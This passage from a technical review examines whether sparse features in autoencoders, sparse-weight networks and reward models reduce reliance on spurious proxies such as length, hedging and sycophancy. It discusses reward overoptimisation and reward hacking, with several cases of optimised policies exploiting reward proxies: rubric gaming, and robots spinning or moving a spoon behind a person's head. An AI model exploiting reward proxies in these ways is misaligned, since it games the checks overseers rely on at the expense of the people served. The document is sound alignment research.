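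Some of their SAEs were trained on Waterbirds images and others on ImageNet. The Waterbirds SAEs, with 64 active latents, gave no improvement at any layer under the strict rule and reached at most 30.2% under the relaxed one. The 36.6% came from an ImageNet SAE with an L1 penalty instead of a fixed cap. We would expect this if the Waterbirds SAEs had blended birds with their backgrounds. But the SAEs also differed in other ways, and on CelebA, those trained on CelebA images did about as well as the others (86.1% against 86.7% under the relaxed rule).

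### What remains after deletion

An SAE never reproduces a network's internal values exactly. The original values are the sum of the reconstruction and an error:

x = x̂ + ε

Deleting latent j subtracts its contribution from x but leaves ε unchanged, so any part of the proxy in ε still reaches the rest of the network. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, ε accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. In Joseph and colleagues' general TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, it accounted for 17 to 32%, which may be one reason deletion helped less with CLIP. Even a small share can matter, because a classifier can give a large weight to a direction that varies little.

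Discarding the error would close this route, but the network needs some of the information the error contains. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the main channel between layers, Pythia-70M became much worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Improving the dictionary is less drastic. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised SAEs for rare concepts, and in the SHIFT test these explained some of the variance that a general SAE had left in the error.

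Deleting one latent can also fail to remove a proxy, because several latents may represent it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe earlier work on feature splitting, in which a general property divides into more specific ones. An SAE might have no latent for water but separate ones for lakes, harbours and surf. Deleting only the latent for lakes would leave the rest of the proxy in place. Splitting also makes a budget harder to interpret, since a budget of 20 latents could cover 20 properties or one property split into 20 parts.

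*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, measures how well an SAE isolates a proxy by automating SHIFT. It trains a simple classifier to predict the proxy, such as gender, and deletes the ten or twenty latents that contribute most to the prediction. It then checks how much better a biased classifier becomes at its intended task. An SAE scores badly if it spreads the proxy over many more latents than the test deletes, or if it blends the proxy with the property the classifier needs.

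### SAE latents and plain linear probes

If latents stand for separate properties, a classifier built on a few of them might rely less on proxies than one built on the network's own units. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using the internal values of Gemma-2-9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, a logistic regression on all the units with an L2 penalty. For the SAE version, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty. Like the lasso, this procedure does not favour core features.

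With plenty of balanced data, the SAE version beat the best alternative on only 2.2% of the tasks. It also had no consistent advantage when examples were few, classes were unequal or labels were wrong.

The researchers also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data, including translated sentences, altered names and unusually difficult grammar. The plain probe usually generalised better. None of these tests was designed to reverse a known proxy, so they are only indirect evidence about spurious features.

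Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether proxies had caused the SAE version's losses on three tasks where it did badly. One language model described the top eight latents for each task, and another ranked them by relevance, with instructions to put spurious ones last. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC on the new data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two tasks. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, they concluded that all eight latents were needed. The improvements were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of data, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

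In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the most relevant latent was too narrow. It had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent seemed to represent exactly what the task required, so a reviewer reading its description would have kept it as a core feature.

The SAE in these tests had an average of 114 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that this may be too few, although they studied smaller models. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with more active latents gave better classifiers. Allowing more active latents might therefore narrow the gap.

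The latents did reveal a proxy that nobody had been looking for. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. When they later ran the plain probe over 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE made the proxy easier to notice, but a person could have found it without the SAE.

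A single latent also did well on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the dataset's labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text was right more often than the plain probe, and a classifier with 128 latents scored between the two. All three had about the same overall accuracy, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. A classifier with one feature has little capacity to fit labelling errors, much as Sagawa and colleagues' smallest networks could not memorise all the exceptions. Low capacity would not protect it from a proxy, because a proxy agrees with most of the labels.

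### Networks with sparse weights

An SAE describes a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models at OpenAI so that almost all the weights were zero. After each training update, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one property over many units.

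The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it, fixing everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for choosing the quotation mark had 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough for a person to follow every step.

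Some units still mix properties, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. Later work has concentrated on interpretation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines how reliable circuits are in models trained at five levels of sparsity.

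No published study appears to have tested whether weight-sparse networks rely less on spurious features. A direct test would be to train sparse and dense models to the same loss on data with a known spurious feature, then evaluate them on data where that feature no longer predicts the answer.

The closest evidence is a shortcut that Gao and colleagues found in one circuit. The task was to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. The model estimated the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, a proxy that works for typical code. However, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list diluted the average enough that the model used only one.

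The researchers predicted both errors by reading the circuit, which supports the claim that sparsity exposes proxies. But sparsity had not removed this proxy, and dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. The simplified circuit for the shortcut has only seven nodes and four connections, so even a very strict limit on weights allows it.

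## Reward models built on sparse features

Several research groups have added SAEs to reward models. Some compute the reward from the latents, and others use the latents to search an ordinary reward model for proxies. The value of either approach depends on which proxies current reward models rely on and how well simpler corrections remove them.

### Proxies in current reward models

Fein and colleagues, who used padded mathematics answers to measure reliance on length, also tested the same five reward models for four other biases: preferences for confident wording, agreement with the user, answer options in certain positions and the writing style of particular language models. Four of the models were close to the best available in early 2026. The fifth, based on the DeBERTa network, is older.

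The table shows the results for length and confident wording. The middle columns give the percentage of questions on which the model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

| Reward model | Original correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after correction | Loss from hedging, before and after correction |
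|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4, −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6, −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1, 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6, 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1, 0.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing on the original answers but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded, presumably because it was longer. The newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's score fell by 25 points. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for long answers overcorrected.

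Hedging lowered accuracy in all five models. A reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident one, because the hedged answer is less misleading. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B did so in only 0.7% of cases.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message. They counted only questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

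They also moved the correct option to different positions in a multiple-choice list. On mathematics questions, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions, compared with 7.6 to 17.2 for the newer models. DeBERTa was biased towards the last option, while the others were biased towards the first over the last.

The evidence about writing style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This could be a bias towards a familiar style, or responses typical of that model may be better on average.

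### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues' correction removes a proxy's direction from the reward model's hidden state, the list of internal values from which it computes the score. For length, they average the hidden states for padded answers, subtract the average for the original answers, and scale the result to a length of 1. If p is this direction and h is the hidden state, the corrected state is

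h′ = h − (p·h)p

In a reward model that computes its score as a weighted sum, w·h, removing the component of h along a unit vector p is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w·p)p. Suppose padding an answer raises p·h by 2, and w·p is −1.5. If padding changes h only along p, it lowers the reward by 3 points before the correction and has no effect on it afterward. The correction produces a new last layer that is generally as dense as the old one.

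As the table shows, it removed most of the hedging penalty and narrowed the gap between padded and original answers. With the corrections for length, hedging and answer order combined, the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction for answer order was less reliable. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it cut DeBERTa's standard deviation across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged at about 7.7.

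Sycophancy was harder to remove without damaging something useful. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a user's wrong suggestion, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it also followed the user less often, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction seems to represent agreement with the user whether or not the user is right. No single direction captured model style either.

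Confidence ratings also carry useful information in some models. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the rating a reward model preferred and its own accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation almost unchanged.

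To use this method, someone must first suspect a proxy and write examples that isolate it. A reward model that computes its score from readable features could, in principle, reveal proxies nobody had suspected.

### How SARM computes a reward

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe such a model, which they call SARM. They argue that ordinary reward models are too opaque for people to tell whether they follow human values or exploit spurious correlations. They built SARM from Llama 3 language models in two stages:

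1. Train a TopK SAE on hidden states from the middle layer, using about a billion tokens of general web text. Use only the last token of each sentence, where the hidden state is more likely to reflect the whole sentence than a single word.
2. Discard the layers above the SAE and the SAE's decoder. Freeze the encoder, and attach a linear head that turns the latents into a reward. Train the head and the layers below the encoder on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

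SARM reads only the last token of the prompt and response. Its reward is

R = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where zⱼ is the value of latent j at that token and wⱼ is its weight in the head. The dictionary has 16 times as many latents as the hidden state has values, and the number that can be active is 3/64 of the size of the hidden state. With a hidden state of 4,096 values, at most 192 of 65,536 latents are active for any response.

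The cap applies to activations, not weights. The head has no sparsity penalty, so it can give a nonzero weight to all 65,536 latents, whereas a dense head on the same hidden state would have only 4,096 weights. Latents for long answers or flattery can therefore stay in the model, and the Bradley-Terry loss will favour positive weights on them if annotators tended to choose such responses.

SARM has an advantage over the networks in the previous section, where part of the proxy could remain in the SAE's reconstruction error after researchers deleted latents. SARM's head takes only the latents as input, so the reconstruction error doesn't enter the reward. Setting wⱼ to zero therefore removes latent j's entire contribution, though other latents may still encode the same property.

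### Do SARM's latents keep their meaning?

What the latents represent can change even when the encoder is frozen, because the layers below it continue to train. Each latent's value before the TopK step depends on how far the hidden state extends in a fixed direction, but training can change which properties of a response move the hidden state in that direction.

For example, suppose a latent originally responds to mathematical reasoning and the head gives it a positive weight. If annotators preferred longer answers, the lower layers could reduce the loss by moving the hidden state 0.5 further along the latent's direction for every 100 words. A 600-word answer would then gain 3 on the "mathematics" latent, whatever its subject. The encoder and the head would look the same as before. (These numbers are invented.)

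Zhang and colleagues did not compare the latents before and after training on preferences. The changes may have been small, since their settings imply fewer than 500 updates at a low learning rate. But one experiment suggests that training can adapt to latents with no initial meaning. When they replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, SARM's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The trained encoder helped, but the model could still learn most of what the benchmark measures without it.

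Zhang and colleagues interpreted the latents after this training, so the descriptions were not outdated. They ran SARM on another preference dataset, collected texts that activated each latent, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common. But a description based on short extracts is likely to name a topic even if the latent also responds to length or style.

GPT-4o described one SARM latent with a positive weight as relating to communication, privacy and ethics, and noted no clear exceptions. The three texts printed with it include a warning about sensitive information and a stock closing line that invites further questions and ends "feel free to ask". Another positively weighted latent, described as guidance and support, responds to a similar line. Because SARM reads only the end of a response, such latents could raise an answer's reward for its polite ending.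 Adding the line to poor answers and measuring the change in reward would test this.

### SARM's benchmark results

SARM's largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The best competitors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison were a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 72.5, and the language model GPT-4.1, which scored 72.3. Newer models have overtaken SARM. Fein and colleagues report that Skywork-Llama-8B led the public ranking when they wrote, and it scored 89.4 in their own tests, though they may have calculated the score differently.

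The comparison shows that a reward model can compute its score from sparse latents and still do well, but it does not show that sparsity improved the model. The other models had different training data, sizes and base models. A fairer test, which Zhang and colleagues did not include, would train a dense head on the same middle layer with the same preference pairs.

They also tested whether they could adjust the model's preferences. They found the latent most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight in the head by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety-related prompts in RewardBench 2, while the distribution of rewards for all other responses hardly changed. Those other responses included the rejected responses to the same prompts, so the latent tracked more than whether the subject was dangerous.

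This experiment is evidence that some latents are specific enough to adjust, but it did not test whether a developer could find and remove a proxy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure SARM's reliance on length, confident wording, sycophancy or any other proxy. A high benchmark score does not rule out such reliance, since four of the five models in Fein and colleagues' study scored well on RewardBench 2 and still showed these biases.

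### Keeping only selected directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, limit the whole model to a fixed set of SAE directions. They leave the language model unchanged and choose the directions by how often the corresponding latents are active in chosen and rejected responses:

score of latent j = share of chosen responses with j active − share of rejected responses with j active

A latent that is active in 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones scores 0.2. Liu and colleagues keep the 128 latents with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest. For each response, they compute the inner product of the hidden state with each latent's direction in the SAE's decoder. A small network with 512 hidden units turns these 256 numbers into a reward. The network has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the reward models they compared it with.

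Like the lasso, this rule does not favour core features. If 60% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain bullet points, a latent for bullet points scores 0.3 and ranks above the one in the previous example.

Their comparison of different inputs raises a further doubt. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly by reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. Two of the datasets concern safety and the third concerns truthful answers.

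| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Values of the selected latents | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions performed almost as well as the whole hidden state. But random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse than the selected ones, so a fairly small set of directions seems to preserve most of the information about preferences however the researchers choose it.

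Projecting the hidden state onto selected directions makes it harder to keep a proxy out. For example, if the hidden state for a long answer contains 10 units of an unselected "long answer" direction, a selected direction with a cosine of 0.1 to it will pick up 1 unit. The reward head can combine many of these small contributions into an estimate of length. Using the latents' own values, which are zero for most responses, should reduce this leakage, but that version was less accurate than the selected directions on all three datasets.

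SparseRM may still generalise better than a dense model. Liu and colleagues used both kinds of reward model to filter a language model's own responses, and trained the language model on the pairs that remained. Filtering with SparseRM gave better results on all three datasets, by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. They attribute this to sparse directions changing less between the original training data and the generated responses. However, the two safety test sets had only 1,000 examples each, so differences of this size could be chance. The filtered responses also differed from the training data in many ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one proxy.

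### Varying sparsity alone

A direct test of sparsity as a defence would vary only the number of features and measure reliance on a known proxy. Both papers varied the number of features but measured only accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active latents allowed in a smaller version of SARM from 48 to 240. Its score on RewardBench 2 stayed between 62.0 and 62.9, with no steady trend. Scores varied far more with the choice of layer, from 36.2 to 64.2. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they kept fewer than 128 directions on each side, and that keeping more than 128 helped little or slightly reduced accuracy.

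Accuracy alone doesn't reveal reliance on a proxy, so the version of SARM with 48 active latents could still rely more on length than the one with 240. Running Fein and colleagues' tests on each version would show whether it does. The sycophancy test would be especially informative, because an SAE might separate "agrees with the user" from "is correct", which a single direction did not.

### Searching ordinary reward models for proxies

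SAEs can also help people to inspect a dense reward model or its training data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses. Their SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 64 can be active for each token. They add up each latent's values at the ends of sentences, separately for chosen and rejected responses, and compute

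s = (chosen total − rejected total) / (chosen total + rejected total + C)

where C is the average combined total across all latents. It prevents rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. With totals of 300 and 100 and a C of 100, s is 0.4.

GPT-4o then took the latents with the largest positive or negative scores and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that received a 5. On 500 random latents, GPT-4o's ratings matched human judgements exactly in over 80% of cases. The rating step was partly meant to discard latents that distinguish chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. The discarded latents would therefore be a good place to look for proxies, although SAFER uses only the ones it keeps.

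The formula for s may favour length. Longer responses have more sentences to sum, so if chosen responses are usually longer, latents of all kinds will tend to score higher. Shi and colleagues' next formula avoids this problem by dividing by the number of tokens. It measures how much more safety-related activity the chosen response in each pair has than the rejected one.

They used this second score to edit the training data. Reversing the labels of a few high-scoring pairs made a new reward model much less safe but hardly affected its performance on ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety. This suggests that the 32 latents track something relevant to safety. The new reward models were still dense, and could still use the proxies that GPT-4o had filtered out of the list.

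Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, looked for proxies more directly in process reward models, which score each step of a solution so that a search program can continue the most promising ones. In one of their examples, a step received a score of 0.973 even though it made the impossible claim that x was at least 5 and at most −5.

Their method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on each layer of the reward model, with eight times as many latents as the hidden state has values and an L1 penalty on the latents.
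2. Label solution steps as normal or as errors that received high scores, and use a t-test to find latents whose average values differ between the two sets.
3. Estimate the score a step would receive with the suspect latent present and with it absent, and take the average.

If a step would score 0.97 with the latent and 0.35 without it, its adjusted score is 0.66. An otherwise identical step without the latent also gets 0.66, so the latent no longer affects how the search ranks the two steps.

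The third step assumes that the latent is unrelated to whether the reasoning is correct, which the t-test can't establish. For example, a latent for difficult algebra might be more active in high-scoring errors because the reward model makes more mistakes on such problems. If the latent also helped the model recognise valid algebra, averaging over it would discard useful information.

Song and colleagues report that the adjustment reduced the problem and improved final answers on the GSM8K and MATH sets of mathematics problems. Adjusting random latents had little effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance to the reward model would have helped. The better answers also suggest that the selected latents were mostly misleading. But people must first find and label examples of the failure before the SAE can help to identify what those examples have in common.

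### Reward models with named attributes

The most readable sparse reward models use a short list of named attributes. In a compositional preference model, which Go and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer chooses attributes such as politeness or humour, and the reward is a weighted sum of a response's scores on them. The list can contain only attributes the developer thought of, so later researchers have tried to extract them from the preference data.

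*Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear preference model to 50 automatically discovered attributes. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the largest positive weights were on "includes educational content" (0.283) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.206). In a dataset of preferences from Reddit, "is longer and more detailed" had a weight of 0.170. The model still rewards length and formatting, but this is visible in its list of weights.

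*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal in annotators' preferences in each of six datasets.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this approach. Its method converts both responses in a pair into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one embedding from the other. An SAE with 32 latents then represents the difference, using four of them on average. A language model describes each latent, and a check discards descriptions that don't match how the latent behaves on new pairs.

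They estimate each latent's effect with a logistic regression:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + β × latent + γ × difference in word count)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Including word count prevents a latent from getting credit merely because it is more common in longer responses. Without this term, latents related to length appeared among the preferences.

A model using all the latents averaged an AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. Larger dictionaries and more active latents improved accuracy only slightly and produced more redundant features.

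The latents revealed preferences that the researchers had not specified in advance. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, a response with headings, lists or bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than one of the same length without them. Responses that refused the user's request had a win rate 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, the win rate was 14 points lower for responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, which suggests that some of reward models' bias against hedging comes from the annotators. Movva and colleagues caution that these features correlate with the annotators' choices but may not have caused them.

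This is good evidence that a sparse description can expose proxies. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive latents helpful for understanding the data. In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices, the explanation matched one of the four active latents in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive latents.

Formatting strongly predicts LMArena votes, so a model restricted to the most predictive attributes would probably keep it. To reduce the preference against refusals, Movva and colleagues changed the labels of the harmful examples instead of deleting the latent. They report that this improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance.

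A short list may also leave out the most important core feature. Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics, programming and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. A reward model built only on their latents would have little basis for scoring a correct solution above a well-formatted wrong one. Using fewer latents would not help, because none of them measures correctness.

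## What optimisation does to a reward with few features

A missing core feature can do more damage in a reward model than in a classifier. A bird classifier that doesn't use shape makes more mistakes, but those mistakes don't change the birds it has to classify. Developers use a reward model to select outputs or to train the model that produces them, so its errors affect later outputs. Responses get longer if the reward model overvalues length, and they can become less accurate if it leaves out accuracy and accuracy takes effort that could go into something it rewards.

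### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, trains the language model to write responses that score higher.

Selection gets stronger as N grows, but slowly. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 about 2.3 and the best of 256 about 2.8. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) standard deviations for this average. Selection also shifts a proxy, such as length, in proportion to its correlation with the score. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score among responses to the same prompt, and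 both are normally distributed, the best of 64 will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations longer than the mean.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on quality. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and selected responses with the smaller models. As N grew, the gold score of the selected responses rose and then fell, following

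gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here α and β are constants fitted for each reward model, and d² is the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model normally writes. The researchers point out that simple random noise in a reward model can't explain the fall, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly. The fall may have happened because the smaller models left out something that mattered.

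### The cost of an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this problem mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a reward. They make four main assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The attributes share limited resources, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor.
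- The reward is continuous, increases with every attribute it covers, and doesn't depend on the others.
- Optimisation continues until the reward is as high as it can get.

The first theorem is that if the optimisation process converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute the reward includes and raise the reward further.

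This might do little harm if the floor is tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit, meaning that optimisation ends at or below any given level of utility if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete reward if and only if the feasible states above any given utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute are sufficient if utility and resource use are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

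For example, suppose that a response has three valued attributes, which share 12 units of effort:

true value = ln a + ln b + ln c

An even split gives the highest possible value, 4.16. Now suppose the reward is only ln a + ln b, c cannot fall below 0.01, and each attribute starts at 2, leaving six units unused.

| Stage | a and b, each | c | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
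| Unused effort goes to a and b | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| Half of c moves to a and b | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Most of c has moved | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| c reaches its floor | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

Optimisation helps at first, because some effort is still unused. After that, the reward rises by another 0.36 while the true value falls by 4.9, ending well below where it started. With a floor closer to zero, the final value could be arbitrarily low. If the true value were simply a + b + c, this harm would not occur, because a unit moved from c to a would be worth just as much.

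Economists have studied the same problem in employment. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer measures.

### Omissions and exploitable proxies

The theorem applies to any reward that omits even one valued attribute, no matter how many features the reward has. A tight limit on features makes such omissions more likely, but it also removes some proxies that optimisation could exploit, and either effect can be larger.

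To compare them, we can add a fourth use of effort to the example that is worthless, such as padding. The table shows the true value after full optimisation when every feature in the reward has the same logarithmic form.

| Features in the reward | True value |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 4.16 |
| a, b, c and padding | 3.30 |
| a and b | −1.02 |
| a | −6.73 |

In this example, including the proxy lowers the true value much less than omitting c does. But if the reward gives 2 points for every unit of padding, with no diminishing returns, optimisation puts 10.5 units into padding and leaves 0.5 for each of the others, so the true value is −2.08. A limit that removed both padding and c would then be an improvement. This case may be more realistic for a linear reward head, in which a feature's contribution keeps growing as the feature grows.

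Fitting a sparse reward to preference data can also remove attributes that matter but vary little in that data. If nearly all the training responses are polite, politeness explains few of the annotators' choices and may get a weight of zero. Optimisation could then make responses less polite without lowering the reward. Feature lists written by people can omit important attributes too. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) uses 13 named features, including factuality, readability and excessive length, with a penalty meant to select the most important, but none of them measures whether a response expresses an appropriate level of confidence.

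Rubrics are a common way to build a reward from a short list of features. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria, and a judge, usually a language model, marks each one as met or not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model beat its starting version when judges used the rubric but lost when they compared overall quality without it. The rubric did not fully cover qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Training with a more accurate judge reduced the drop in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. The remaining drop is what we would expect if some of the harm came from omissions, which a better judge of the listed criteria can't correct.

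Listing an attribute may not be enough to protect it either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose "gives the correct dose" has a weight of 4 and six minor criteria have a weight of 1 each. A response with the wrong dose that meets all six minor criteria scores 0.6, while one with the correct dose that meets only one of them scores 0.5.

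### Causal confusion in robots

Experiments on simulated robots provide more direct evidence about the number of features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied causal confusion, in which a model relies on features that merely correlate with what people want. They used a known true reward to generate preferences between robot movements, trained a small network to predict those preferences, and trained robots to maximise the network's output. The table shows results with 52,326 preference pairs.

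| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards passed the usual held-out test but failed under optimisation. In the reaching task, faster rotation correlated slightly with success in the training data, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front. The network therefore learned to reward movement towards the head in general, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

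Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs step by step. In the reaching task, where these inputs included joint angles and speeds, the robot's performance improved almost linearly as they were removed. This is good evidence that a reward with fewer features can be safer to optimise. But the researchers knew which inputs were irrelevant, whereas a sparsity penalty would have had to choose them from the preference data. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the main problem was that the network misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

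When the reward network had no information about the food, a relevant input, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from leaving the food out of the learned reward.

They also varied the size of the reward network, with mixed results. Larger networks gave steadily better robots only in the feeding task with the most data. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training movements but further from it on the movements that optimisation produced. With language models, the evidence favours larger models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models led to better gold scores overall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*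 (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Length bias after a correction

Optimisation can still bring the problem back after a developer removes a known proxy from a reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this with best-of-64 selection on one older and four recent reward models. One correction it tested fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the scores. On responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

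That figure pools responses to different prompts, but best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt. The table shows the correlation within prompts, before and after the correction, on AlpacaEval and on the mathematics questions in GSM8K.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168, 0.048 | 0.297, 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.099 | 0.030, 0.146 |
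| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134, −0.065 | 0.022, 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065, −0.138 | −0.005, 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088, −0.228 | −0.024, 0.074 |

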